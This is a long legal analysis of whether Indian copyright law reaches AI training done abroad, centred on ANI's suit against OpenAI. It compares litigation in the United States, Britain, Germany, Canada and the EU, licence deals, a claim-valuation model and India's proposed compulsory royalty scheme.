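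The deadline for claims passed in March 2026. Owners of books that did not qualify received nothing but kept the right to sue Anthropic separately, though they would have to do so soon. Anthropic downloaded the collections in 2021 and 2022, and American law allows three years to sue. Most courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have, and Anthropic could argue that the three years began in 2024 or 2025 because of the publicity around *Bartz*.

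The 3,000 dollars is a poor guide to the price of training on a book, because Anthropic was settling piracy claims after winning on training. Anthropic also faced statutory damages, which an Indian publisher with unregistered books could not claim. Such a publisher would probably have to accept less.

### How much would an American case cost?

The New York Times reported spending $10.8 million on generative AI litigation in 2024, more than the $7.5 million ANI had asked for its licence. At $3,000 a book, a publisher would need to win payment for 3,600 books to cover that year's costs. Few publishers would have to spend as much as the Times, which was leading the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, but many Indian newspapers couldn't afford even a tenth of that amount.

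American lawyers can work for a share of the winnings, which Indian advocates are not allowed to do. This helps owners of registered works more than others, because a lawyer paid from the award will want statutory damages, which require registration. Joining a group would also reduce the cost. The Toronto Star, for instance, is suing the Canadian developer Cohere in New York alongside American publishers. Indian publishers that joined the litigation against OpenAI could use evidence others had already obtained, but would have less control over the arguments.

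Evidence is easier to get in an American suit. Each side can demand documents and question the other's engineers under oath, and the New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Even so, developers' answers can be incomplete. In September 2026, a Californian judge called it "rather fanciful" that Meta had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, Law360 reported in *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. An Indian publisher would need money to challenge such answers.

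ANI might get some of this evidence without suing in America. A federal statute lets a party to a foreign case ask an American court to order a person or company in that court's district to produce evidence. ANI could ask a court in San Francisco for records of where OpenAI's crawlers ran. OpenAI would object that the Delhi court can order it to produce the same records, and American judges take that into account. The request would still cost far less than a full copyright suit.

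A Delhi court could perhaps apply American law. In *Lucasfilm v. Ainsworth* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that an English court could decide whether a maker of Star Wars helmets had infringed American copyright. If Indian judges followed that approach, ANI could sue OpenAI in Delhi over copying in California. ANI could not use Section 62, which covers suits under the Indian Act, so it would have to base jurisdiction on OpenAI's business in Delhi. The claim would be new in India, and ANI would still have to overcome OpenAI's fair use defence.

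### Can a British court deal with training done elsewhere?

Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in Britain, but dropped its claim over training during the trial. Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training or development in the United Kingdom, as Tobitt (2025) reported. It also abandoned its copyright claim over the generated images, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

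The High Court therefore never ruled on the training claim, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith later had wording added to her order to make that clear, as Mondaq reported. Still, Getty dropped the claim, and if a large agency couldn't bring foreign training within British law when suing a London company, an Indian newspaper is unlikely to do it against a Californian one. LexisNexis' *Getty v Stability AI* (2025) adds that both sides could afford the litigation, which most Indian publishers could not.

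Getty also argued that importing the finished model was unlawful. British law prohibits importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights met this test because creating them in Britain would have infringed (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

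In November 2025 the judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article". But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they had never stored Getty's photographs. On Mondaq's reading of the ruling, a developer could still infringe by making a model available in Britain if a copyright owner showed that the model contained copies.

Getty then obtained permission to appeal. It argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it contains no copy of any picture, as long as making it involved infringement. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case in November 2026.

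A win for Getty would matter a good deal to Indian owners, because they could then sue in Britain over a model trained in America without showing that the model had memorised anything. Much commercial training would presumably have infringed copyright if done in Britain, where the exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. The argument works best against developers whose weights people download in Britain, such as Meta or DeepSeek. It is weaker against OpenAI over ChatGPT, because the main models stay on OpenAI's computers and British users receive only the answers.

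### Why did the Munich court reach a different result on memorisation?

A week after the *Getty* judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that a model contains a copy of a text if it has memorised the text and a simple prompt can make it repeat the words, even though the copy exists only as numbers spread across the model's parameters. It also held that ChatGPT's answers that reproduced the lyrics were further infringements, and that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for them.

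OpenAI relied on Europe's exception for text and data mining. The court accepted that the exception could cover copies made to prepare training data, but not lyrics that stayed in the finished model. In its view, that copying went beyond analysis and harmed the songwriters' ability to sell their work.

Different facts explain much of the difference between the two rulings. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could repeat lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures. The courts also seem to disagree about what counts as storage, and appeal courts in both countries may have to settle that. The Munich judgment was open to appeal when it was issued.

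GEMA did not have to challenge the training itself, and an Indian music label or publisher could bring the same kind of claim if ChatGPT repeated its Hindi film lyrics to users in Germany. OpenAI might dispute whether a model on an American server is a copy in Germany, but the answers would clearly appear there. The damages would probably be modest, because a German court would mainly compensate for use in Germany, where these songs have a smaller audience than in India.

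A music owner may be able to get help from a collecting society. The Indian Performing Right Society and GEMA belong to an international network whose members represent each other's songwriters, though the agreements between them might not cover AI training. An Indian newspaper has no equivalent organisation to sue on its behalf.

Newspapers may benefit more from a case about Gemini that a Hungarian publisher brought against Google. In November 2026 an adviser to the European Union's highest court suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows its advisers but doesn't have to. If it follows this one, Indian publishers could use the ruling in any EU country against answers that reproduce their articles.

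### What have the Canadian courts decided?

In separate recent cases, Canadian judges have dealt with both questions now before the Delhi judges. In November 2024 news organisations including the Toronto Star and The Globe and Mail sued OpenAI in Ontario over the training of ChatGPT. OpenAI challenged the court's jurisdiction, but a year later Justice Jessica Kimmel held that the court could hear the copyright claims and had power over some of the OpenAI companies, as the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2025) reported.

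She did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covered the copying. *Jurisdictional Ruling Opens Door for Canadian Copyright Claims Against AI Companies* (2026), a note by the Canadian law firm Carters, describes the ruling as one on jurisdiction that leaves the merits open. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, and the suit is going ahead. By that date, several of the publishers had also sued Anthropic in Ontario, according to The Canadian Press' *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario* (2026).

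Eleven days after the Ontario appeal ruling, Canada's Federal Court gave developers a significant win in *Clare v. Meta*, a proposed class action by four authors over the training of Llama. Justice Gagné struck out the claim because the copying and training had happened in the United States, as Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec, where Meta has made the same argument.

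These decisions are compatible because the Ontario courts have ruled only on jurisdiction, while *Clare* was decided on territorial reach. The newspapers could try to distinguish *Clare* by showing that OpenAI's crawlers fetched articles from computers in Canada. In *SOCAN v. CAIP* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the Act can apply to a cross-border internet transmission if it has a "real and substantial connection" with Canada. That case concerned communicating music to the public, so the newspapers would have to persuade a judge to extend its reasoning to copying.

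*Clare* came three days after OpenAI filed its challenge in Delhi, and OpenAI will presumably cite it. The Delhi High Court noted in July that Indian judges often look to foreign rulings, while accounting for differences in legislation. In TechnoLlama, Guadamuz concluded from the July judgment that courts were leaning towards letting suits proceed where people experience the effects of training. The Ontario appeal ruling fits that trend, but *Clare* suggests that a court may still reject the training claim before trial.

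Suing in Canada makes little sense for most Indian publishers. The Ontario claimants have newsrooms and readers there, but OpenAI could argue that a dispute between an Indian newspaper and a Californian company belongs in another country. The Indian publisher would also have a weaker argument on territorial reach than the Canadian newspapers, because its articles probably came from Indian or American computers. It can't expect the Canadian government to clarify the law soon, either. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that the courts would determine where to draw the line, according to Norton Rose Fulbright.

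### How does the EU's AI Act reach training abroad?

The EU's AI Act avoids the question of where copying happened by regulating the sale of the model. Article 53 requires a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting owners' decisions to opt out of commercial text and data mining. The Act's preamble states that this duty should apply wherever the training took place, so that a developer cannot gain an advantage by training under weaker rules.

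The preamble guides interpretation but is not a rule, so a developer could argue that Article 53 requires only a policy on copying that EU law already covers. No court has settled this. The European Commission can fine companies that break these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This power began in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

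An Indian publisher can make limited use of the Act by putting an opt-out in a form that crawlers read, such as its website's robots.txt file, and complaining if a developer ignores it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code promising to accept complaints from copyright owners, but Meta refused to sign. The Act does not give publishers damages, and opting out now will not remove their articles from models already trained.

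It may also help with proof. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template calls for most of them to list the crawled websites that supplied the most data. An Indian newspaper that found its domain listed could use the summary as evidence in Delhi or New York. A small publisher's site probably wouldn't appear.

India could adopt a similar rule for models sold to Indian users, even if none of the copying happened in India, but this would require new legislation.

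### Which country offers the best chance?

| | Can an Indian publisher sue there? | Does local law cover training done elsewhere? | What has succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, usually without registration if the work first appeared in India | Generally no, but OpenAI trains there | The *Bartz* settlement over pirated books; Thomson Reuters' claim against Ross |
| United Kingdom | Yes, over acts in Britain | Not directly; Getty's appeal may allow claims over imported models | No copyright claim over training; Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over watermarks |
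| Germany | Yes, over acts in Germany | Not directly, but a model that memorised a work may infringe | GEMA's claim over lyrics |
| Canada | Difficult without a Canadian connection | No, according to *Clare*; undecided in the Ontario case | The Ontario newspapers' case on jurisdiction |
| EU, under the AI Act | No, but it can complain | Yes, as a condition of selling the model | A duty to respect opt-outs, without payment to owners |

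A book publisher with American registrations and evidence of piracy should consider suing in the United States however the Delhi appeal is decided. A music company that can get a chatbot to repeat its lyrics has a good case in Germany, though perhaps not one that would bring in much money. For a newspaper with free articles and no registrations, suing in the United States over training would probably cost more than it could win. If the Indian Act does not cover training abroad, that newspaper would do better to collect evidence of infringing answers and sue in India over those.

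## How does the question of reach affect licence deals?

AI companies have so far paid publishers mainly through licences and settlements rather than court awards. OpenAI's appeal could therefore affect what Indian publishers earn even if none of them ever takes a training claim to judgment. If the Copyright Act applies to training abroad, a publisher negotiating with OpenAI can threaten to sue at home. Otherwise, the publisher must threaten a costlier suit in another country or find something else to bargain with.

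### What gives a publisher bargaining power?

A developer buys a licence when that is cheaper or safer than going without one. A publisher can push a developer towards buying by credibly threatening to sue, by blocking the developer's crawlers, or by having content the developer still needs.

A publisher can't take back text that a developer has already trained on, so the developer has little reason to pay for it unless it might lose in court. How credible that threat is depends on the publisher's chances of winning and whether it can afford to sue. Some Indian publishers could probably afford to sue in Delhi but not in New York, so the finding on reach matters more to them than it would to a large American newspaper.

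Blocking crawlers protects future articles. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and for ChatGPT's search, and a publisher can refuse one and allow the other in its robots.txt file. Crawlers can ignore that file, so some publishers also use services that refuse the crawler's connection. Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for many websites, offers such a service, and in July 2025 it began testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. Neil Vogel, the head of the American magazine publisher People Inc., said that year that blocking had led AI companies to negotiate.

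OpenAI put ANI's site on its blocklist in the same month that ANI offered it a licence. OpenAI probably thought it could manage without the site, and ANI's reports were still available on its subscribers' sites. A news agency could require subscribers to block AI crawlers from its reports, but some would want a discount because they could lose readers by blocking search crawlers.

Blocking also comes too late for text already in archives such as Common Crawl's, which developers can use without visiting the publisher's site. A government committee made this point in *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT).

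A developer needs a publisher's content less if it can get similar material elsewhere. Several outlets will usually have reported the same cabinet reshuffle, so none of them can charge much for their coverage. A newspaper with a large archive in Marathi or Tamil, or with investigations behind a paywall, has material that is harder to replace.

### What did ANI's offer do to its case?

In a letter dated 3 October 2024, ANI offered OpenAI all the digital video, images, photographs and news content it owned or controlled for 7.5 million US dollars. ANI filed the letter with its suit, presumably to show that its content had a price and that OpenAI had declined to pay it.

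Sibal, OpenAI's counsel, used the letter to argue that ANI had put a figure on its own claim, so money could compensate ANI if it won at trial. Ramanujan, one of the court's advisers, thought that ANI's request for an order making OpenAI take a licence supported the same conclusion. Justice Bansal agreed in paragraph 265 of the Delhi High Court judgment and gave this as one of his reasons for refusing an injunction.

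His reasoning is conventional, and ANI could hardly have avoided it by not sending the letter. ANI's business is selling licences, so OpenAI could have pointed to ANI's contracts with newspapers instead. A publisher that has refused to license AI training to anyone would be better placed to argue that it wants control over its work and not just a fee.

ANI can reasonably reply that an owner who offers to sell at a price has not agreed to let the buyer take the goods first and argue about payment for years. If courts always leave such owners to claim damages later, developers get something close to a compulsory licence, even though Parliament has not enacted one for AI training and nobody has set the payment.

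The letter is also limited evidence of damages, because it gives only an asking price and covers video and photographs that OpenAI may not have used to train the models in the suit. The judge did not mention how long the licence would last, so the price is hard to compare with the annual fees in other deals.

Other publishers can still discuss prices before suing. Indian evidence law lets the parties to a civil dispute agree that neither will use an offer in court, and a publisher would be wise to get that agreement before naming a price. If the developer refuses, the publisher has to decide whether the chance of a deal is worth weakening a later request for an injunction.

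### How much have AI companies paid publishers?

Companies rarely publish their terms, so most of the known prices come from press reports or from what a publisher told its shareholders.

| Deal | Reported price | What the AI company gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products | Current and archived articles, to answer questions and improve its products |
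| OpenAI and Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | Training and use in answers |
| Microsoft and HarperCollins, November 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, shared equally with the author | Training on books whose authors agree |
| Amazon and the New York Times, May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Training, and summaries and extracts in Amazon's products |

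These are large publishers, so their prices are a poor guide to what a smaller one could expect. The Information, an American technology news site, reported in January 2024 that OpenAI was offering some publishers between 1 million and 5 million dollars a year. At those rates, ANI's 7.5 million would have paid for between eighteen months and seven and a half years. ANI's price therefore looks fairly ordinary for an international publisher, though perhaps high for a company whose customers republish its work on open websites.

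The closest comparison for ANI is probably the Associated Press (AP), another news agency. OpenAI agreed in July 2023 to license part of AP's text archive, but neither side disclosed the price. ANI told the Delhi court that OpenAI had licensed content from "similarly-placed news agencies" and had chosen not to pay ANI.

OpenAI can explain the difference without conceding that it owed ANI anything. AP's archive goes back decades and may be more useful than recent reports that are free online. A licence also gives the developer a reliable feed and removes the risk of a suit, and part of the price is for those benefits. The deals show that a market for training licences exists, but not how much of each payment is for permission that copyright law requires.

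The Times of India joined a paid Google pilot in December 2025, alongside publications such as The Guardian and Der Spiegel. Google said it would test AI-written article overviews on the participants' Google News pages. It did not present the pilot as a licence for past training. The Times Group belongs to the Digital News Publishers Association, which supported ANI in court, so an Indian publisher can evidently accept payment from one AI company while opposing another's legal arguments. Other Indian publishers may have signed agreements privately, since these deals are often confidential.

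Justice Bansal's view of fair dealing gives developers a reason to offer less for licences, which publishers want to prevent. In August, the Hindustan Times opinion article *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warned developers against misreading the interim order and violating copyright as a result. The warning is fair, because a later court could reject the fair dealing defence. But a developer that expects to keep the defence will pay only for protection against the risk of losing it and for whatever else the licence offers.

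### Why is payment for retrieval different?

A developer collects an article for training once and can keep using what the model learned from it. For retrieval, it needs the article when someone asks a question, and it keeps needing new ones. A publisher that blocks retrieval therefore withholds articles the developer doesn't yet have.

Several AI companies have made deals to pay for this kind of access. In January 2025 Google agreed to take a feed of current news from AP for its Gemini app. In August 2025 Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers whose work its products use, and promised them 80% of the revenue from a new subscription. People Inc. later agreed to let Microsoft's Copilot use its articles, with Microsoft paying according to use. A retrieval agreement can also include links back to the publisher's site, which are irrelevant to training.

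If OpenAI won on reach, the legal side of these negotiations would barely change, because ChatGPT's answers appear in India no matter where OpenAI trained the model. But the July finding on ChatGPT's short answers lets a developer argue that it needs no licence to summarise facts in its own words.

Blocking is therefore often the better way to put pressure on an AI company over retrieval, at least for a publisher with exclusive reporting. It works less well for a wire agency whose customers keep their sites open. A newspaper that disappears from ChatGPT's answers also loses any readers who would have followed a link from them.

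A developer negotiating a retrieval licence may ask the publisher to release all its existing claims, and the publisher might agree for little money if it thinks Indian law doesn't reach training done abroad. Until the appeal judges decide, the publisher would do better to price that release separately or leave past training out of the contract. It could also ask for a further payment if the courts later hold that the Act applies and that training is not fair dealing.

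### What is a training claim worth?

A simple calculation shows how much the appeal could change a publisher's position. All the figures here are illustrative, and the probabilities are not estimates of what the Delhi judges will do. The value of a training claim is roughly:

chance that Indian law applies × chance that fair dealing fails × damages − costs

Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that Indian law applies and, if it does, a 0.4 chance that the fair dealing defence fails. Suppose also that damages would be $7.5 million, the price ANI asked for, and that the publisher's costs would be $0.5 million. The expected award is then 0.6 × 0.4 × $7.5 million, or $1.8 million, which leaves $1.3 million after costs.

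If the court rules that the Act applies, the probability that it applies becomes 1 and the claim is worth $2.5 million. If the court rules that the Act doesn't apply, suing would cost the publisher half a million dollars with no chance of an award. The publisher would not sue, so the claim is worth nothing.

The result is very sensitive to the chance of defeating fair dealing:

| Does Indian law apply? | Chance that fair dealing fails | Value of the claim |
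|---|---|---|
| 0.6 chance | 0.4 | $1.3 million |
| Certain | 0.4 | $2.5 million |
| No | Any | Nothing |
| 0.6 chance | 0.1 | Nothing, because costs exceed the expected award by $50,000 |
| Certain | 0.1 | $250,000 |

A publisher who thinks the July view of fair dealing will probably survive therefore gains little from a favourable ruling on reach. A win on either issue is worth more when the publisher has a better chance on the other.

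The same figures give a rough settlement range. If OpenAI also expects to spend 0.5 million on the case, it should be willing to pay up to 2.3 million to settle, and the publisher should accept anything above 1.3 million. If the Act is certain to cover training abroad, the range rises to between 2.5 million and 3.5 million. If the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI has no reason to pay anything for the Indian training claim.

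A favourable ruling would not help every publisher, because suing is expensive. At the original probabilities, a suit is worth bringing only if damages exceed about 2.1 million dollars. If Indian law were certain to cover training done abroad, that threshold would fall to 1.25 million. This would bring some mid-sized publishers into the licensing market, but a magazine whose licence might fetch 50,000 dollars would still need to join a group and share the legal costs.

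Other publishers also have a reason to let ANI go first. If they can wait for a ruling on reach without losing their claims, they have a 0.6 chance of holding a claim worth 2.5 million, and otherwise they spend nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5 million on average, compared with 1.3 million for suing immediately. The extra 200,000 comes from avoiding the costs of a case they would lose. But if the three-year limit on claims ran out while they waited, they would lose more than they saved.

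The calculation leaves out several factors. The publisher must still prove that it owns the work and that the developer copied it, and a court might award much less than an asking price. Delay also reduces the claim's value. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an award of 7.5 million paid in five years is worth about 4.7 million today, which cuts the value of the original claim from 1.3 million to about 0.6 million, although a court could add interest. The loser may also have to pay some of the winner's costs.

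Some omitted factors would raise the value. The publisher might have a separate claim over the model's output, or a claim in another country. A developer might also pay more than one suit is worth to avoid a ruling that hundreds of other publishers could use. But news of a generous settlement could encourage those publishers to sue.

### What has the government committee proposed?

Most Indian authors and publishers will never have a claim large enough to justify a suit. In December 2025, a committee set up by DPIIT proposed a compulsory licence under which they would be paid without suing. Developers could train on any copyright work they had lawful access to, and owners would receive a royalty but could not refuse permission.

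The committee began work in April 2025. Its members included Ramanujan, who was already advising the Delhi court, and Ameet Datta, a lawyer for the news publishers and record producers supporting ANI. Most of the technology companies it consulted wanted an exception that would let them train without paying. The content industry's representatives all wanted voluntary licences.

Like Justice Bansal, the committee thought that negotiating with every owner would be impractical. It noted that the web might contain works by a billion owners, and that new developers would struggle to buy licences for material that established companies already had. But it thought an exception for commercial training would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation", and that an opt-out would be little help to small creators who might not know about it or be able to check whether developers respected it. Thyagarajan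 points out that the committee did not finally decide whether existing fair dealing law protected training.

Under the committee's scheme, the developer would pay a percentage of the revenue from AI systems trained on copyright works. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, subject to court review. The money would go to a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), whose members would be organisations representing copyright owners, one for each class of work. Those organisations would pay owners who had registered their works, including those who had not joined an organisation.

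The percentage would apply to global revenue, according to Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*, a law firm's guide to the proposal. The rate would be flat and reviewed every three years, and a start-up would owe nothing until its product earned money. Developers would file a summary of their training data so that CRCAT could divide the royalties between text, music and other kinds of work. If no organisation represented a group of creators, a welfare fund would hold their share. If they formed one within three years, the new organisation would receive the money.

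Intepat adds that the licence would not let developers get around paywalls, logins or technical protection. A newspaper could therefore keep some bargaining power by putting its articles behind a paywall. A publisher with a free site would lose most of its control over training on its articles, and it is doubtful whether a robots.txt request would make access unlawful.

### Would the scheme cover training abroad?

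The answer depends on what the royalty pays for, and commentators disagree about that. Intepat considers it unresolved how models trained abroad and used in India would be treated. A more confident reading, published on Mondaq, is that a company that trains a model in one country may face consequences in another where it sells the model, and that the proposal takes this into account.

The Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law & Regulation, part of Jindal Global Law School near Delhi, argues in its *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* that the scheme could not cover training on foreign servers. The Centre reasons that the Copyright Act applies only in India, so a developer that copies works abroad doesn't infringe copyright under the Act, doesn't need the licence and can't be made to pay for it. The Centre therefore expected developers to keep their training outside India while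 still selling to Indian customers.

This is a good objection if the royalty is the price of permission to copy. A ruling in OpenAI's appeal that the Act does not cover training done abroad would then let foreign developers decline the licence, while Sarvam and other companies that train in India would have to pay.

The objection is weaker if the royalty is a condition of selling an AI system in India. *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), a comment by the European policy organisation Open Future, describes the proposal in roughly these terms, as a move from permission for training to payment when a system is in use. Parliament could write the law that way. In *GVK Industries v. Income Tax Officer* (2011), the Supreme Court accepted that Parliament may make laws about events abroad if they have a real connection with India, and selling a chatbot to Indians would probably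 be enough of a connection. But the law would have to impose the charge clearly, without relying on the idea that the foreign training infringed Indian copyright.

The fair dealing finding creates a similar problem. Before the July judgment, the Centre argued that someone who isn't infringing doesn't need a statutory licence. If Justice Bansal's view of fair dealing survives, Parliament would have to require payment even for training that the Act currently permits.

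### What about models already trained?

The scheme would apply to some past training, but the sources differ on how. Digital Watch's *India moves toward mandatory AI royalty regime* reports that developers with profitable models already trained on copyright works would have to pay. The Cyril Shroff Centre reads the licence itself as retroactive, which would make the earlier copying lawful, but Intepat thinks that existing law would still govern past use and that owners would keep their claims.

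Parliament could impose a royalty on an old model's future earnings without cancelling liability for the copying that produced it. But if the licence were retroactive in the Centre's sense, ANI could lose its training claim against OpenAI and receive a share of a collective royalty instead.

The Centre also found that the proposal would treat pirated works oddly. It would require lawful access only for future training, but the licence would cover past training, so a developer that had trained on pirated novels could pay the royalty and escape liability for them. The committee apparently wanted to leave the courts to decide whether past access was lawful, but the Centre doubts that judges could find infringement if the amended Act had already licensed the use.

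### Why do both sides object?

Technology companies object most strongly to paying a share of global revenue. *Response to Working Paper* (2026), by the American technology trade association CCIA, asks why Indian rights holders should receive money earned from customers in countries where Indian copyright law doesn't apply. CCIA warns that if other countries copied the scheme, a developer could owe shares of the same revenue in several countries. It also predicts that some developers would exclude Indian material to avoid the charge, leaving their models with poorer knowledge of India.

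That last prediction depends on how the royalty rule is drafted. If using any Indian work triggered a royalty on all the developer's revenue, leaving Indian works out could save a lot of money. If the royalty applied to every system sold in India, leaving them out would save nothing and make the product worse.

A global royalty might also hurt Indian start-ups. Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank, argues that it would look like a penalty on those that expand abroad, and that some would move to Singapore or the United States. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, had already dissented from within the committee. It preferred an exception for text and data mining, with machine-readable opt-outs for free websites and contractual ones for other content. In a later submission, Nasscom said the government had not studied India's existing licensing market and risked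 setting the wrong price.

The main loss for owners would be the right to refuse. The Indian Music Industry told the committee that owners should be able to authorise or deny the use of their work. A record label that can refuse can ask for a high price, but under the scheme it would get whatever the rate-setting committee decided. Owners have an unlikely ally in CCIA, which argues that fixed rates would cap publishers' income and discourage direct deals that reward good work. CCIA's members would presumably also benefit from paying nothing to the many owners who have no such deals.

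The Cyril Shroff Centre doubts that individual creators would gain much, because CRCAT would have to divide the money among so many of them. It also thinks owners and developers would be underrepresented on the committee setting the rate. Some of its criticisms apply to any large collective scheme, where someone must check who wrote each work, remove duplicates and decide whether a poem should earn as much as a textbook.

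The scheme could also face a legal challenge. CCIA argues that retroactive royalties would be unfair under Indian Supreme Court precedent. Intepat raises a concern about the Berne Convention, which permits exceptions to the reproduction right only in "certain special cases". A licence for training on every kind of lawfully accessible work is not obviously a special case, although the royalty would make it easier to defend than an unpaid exception.

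### Has the government acted on the proposal?

The committee's work appears to have stalled. The public consultation closed on 6 February 2026, after a thirty-day extension. The committee had also promised a second paper by February, on issues such as who owns an AI system's output and who is liable when it infringes. It still hadn't prepared that paper by 4 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

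A DPIIT official said in December 2025 that the government was working to amend the law within three years, as *Copyright Act likely to be amended to address AI issues* (2025) reported. A publisher deciding now whether to sue or sign a licence can therefore expect the existing Act to apply for some time. The proposal may still affect negotiations, because a developer that expects to pay a compulsory royalty in 2028 might resist a long licence today or insist on deducting the royalty from its fee.

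### Would a royalty on Indian business make reach less important?

A royalty on sales in India would make the dispute over reach much less important for future training. Developers would pay because they sell chatbots in India, so nobody would have to establish where a crawler ran or which computer sent it a page. Sarvam and OpenAI would pay on the same terms for their Indian customers.

Limiting the royalty to Indian revenue would also answer the strongest objection to the committee's scheme. CCIA opposes the royalty altogether, but says that any payment should depend on the Indian market alone. Owners would receive much less under this limit. If a hypothetical developer earned $20 billion worldwide and $200 million in India, a 1% royalty would raise $200 million on worldwide revenue but only $2 million on Indian revenue.

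At that rate, a developer would need 750 million dollars of Indian revenue before its royalty reached the 7.5 million dollars that ANI wanted for itself, and ANI would have to share the royalty with every other registered owner. Charging by the number of Indian users, or setting a minimum payment, would raise more money in India, where many people use chatbots without paying. Either method would also fall hardest on companies that offer free access, and some might withdraw it.

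Even with the royalty, a publisher seeking damages for past training would have to show that the Act covered that training, unless Parliament cancelled existing claims. Retrieval might need separate rules because the December proposal deals mainly with training. CCIA fears, however, that fetching Indian content to answer a question could also require a payment. For a large newspaper, individual retrieval licences could easily be worth more than its share of a collective royalty.

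## How would a ruling either way change later Indian cases?

Justice Bansal found that the Copyright Act can apply to training abroad and that training is fair dealing. ANI's appeal and OpenAI's challenge put both findings before the Division Bench, which can uphold or reverse each one, or leave the question of whether the Act applies to training abroad for the trial. The table shows what would happen to three kinds of claim.

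| Finding on reach | Finding on fair dealing | Claim over training abroad | Claim over training in India | Claim over answers shown in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | Upheld | Probably fails, as ANI's did | Probably fails | Open |
| Upheld | Reversed | Can succeed | Can succeed | Open |
| Left for trial | Upheld | Probably fails, whatever a trial shows about reach | Probably fails | Open |
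| Left for trial | Reversed | Depends on a later ruling about reach | Can succeed | Open |
| Reversed | Upheld | Fails | Probably fails | Open |
| Reversed | Reversed | Fails | Can succeed | Open |

"Open" means a publisher can still win by showing that an answer repeats a substantial part of its work. Justice Bansal rejected ANI's examples because the wording was too different from its own, so neither finding under challenge affects this claim.

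Whether the Act covers training abroad matters most if ANI wins on fair dealing. Whether a foreign developer owes damages for training might then depend entirely on that question. If the fair dealing defence is upheld, most training claims fail wherever the servers are. A few might still succeed, because the judge relied partly on ANI's lack of evidence of lost income. A textbook publisher with such evidence could still need the Act to cover training abroad.

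The judges could also reverse the fair dealing finding on narrow grounds. If they held only that OpenAI had treated ANI unfairly, for example by paying ANI's competitors, the next claimant would have to prove unfairness on its own facts. If they held that commercial training is not "private or personal use, including research", every copyright owner would benefit.

If the judges dismissed ANI's appeal only because ANI had not proved harm, the July findings would stand, but without a higher court's support. While the facts about OpenAI's crawlers remain untested, the judges seem more likely to do this, or to leave the question of territorial reach for the trial, than to clearly reverse the July findings on that question.

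### Would an OpenAI win stop publishers from suing in India?

According to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune, a win for OpenAI could leave local publishers unable to challenge offshore training in Indian courts. The last two rows of the table support this for claims under the Copyright Act. The report's qualifier "potentially" is justified because OpenAI might win only a ruling that the question needs a trial.

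But publishers would lose less than the statement might suggest, because fair dealing already defeats most of these claims, at least provisionally. An OpenAI win on whether publishers can sue over training done abroad would mainly take away what they could gain if ANI's own appeal succeeds.

Even if OpenAI wins, a newspaper in Delhi can sue there over chatbot answers that copy its articles. OpenAI's challenge is therefore narrower than the dispute the same report describes, which is whether publishers can sue where people use chatbots or only where companies build and train them.

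A publisher can also make it harder for OpenAI to end a suit early if it includes both claims. The Supreme Court has held that a judge cannot reject only part of a plaint (the document that starts a suit) for failing to disclose a valid claim. The rules for commercial suits do allow summary judgment on part of a case, so OpenAI could still ask for it on the training claim. If the court granted it, the publisher would lose that claim without a trial but keep the rest of its suit.

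### How far would the ruling bind other judges?

A Division Bench's rulings on questions of law bind single judges of the Delhi High Court and the district judges in Delhi who hear smaller commercial cases. Judges elsewhere in India need not follow them, so the High Courts in Bombay, Madras and Calcutta could each read the same Act differently until the Supreme Court settled the point.

This matters because many publishers would not sue in Delhi. In *Indian Performing Rights Society v. Sanjay Dalia* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a copyright owner whose head office is where the infringement happened must sue there, not in a distant city where it has a branch. A Mumbai record label complaining about answers shown in Mumbai would therefore normally sue in Mumbai. That label can still argue before the Bombay High Court that the Act reaches training abroad if OpenAI wins in Delhi, and a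 developer can repeat OpenAI's argument there if OpenAI loses.

The ruling would also be interim. In *State of Assam v. Barak Upatyaka* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an interim order that does not finally decide an issue is not a precedent, and that the reasons given for it are tentative. On a strict view, the Division Bench's decision on ANI's appeal might not bind anyone in a later suit.

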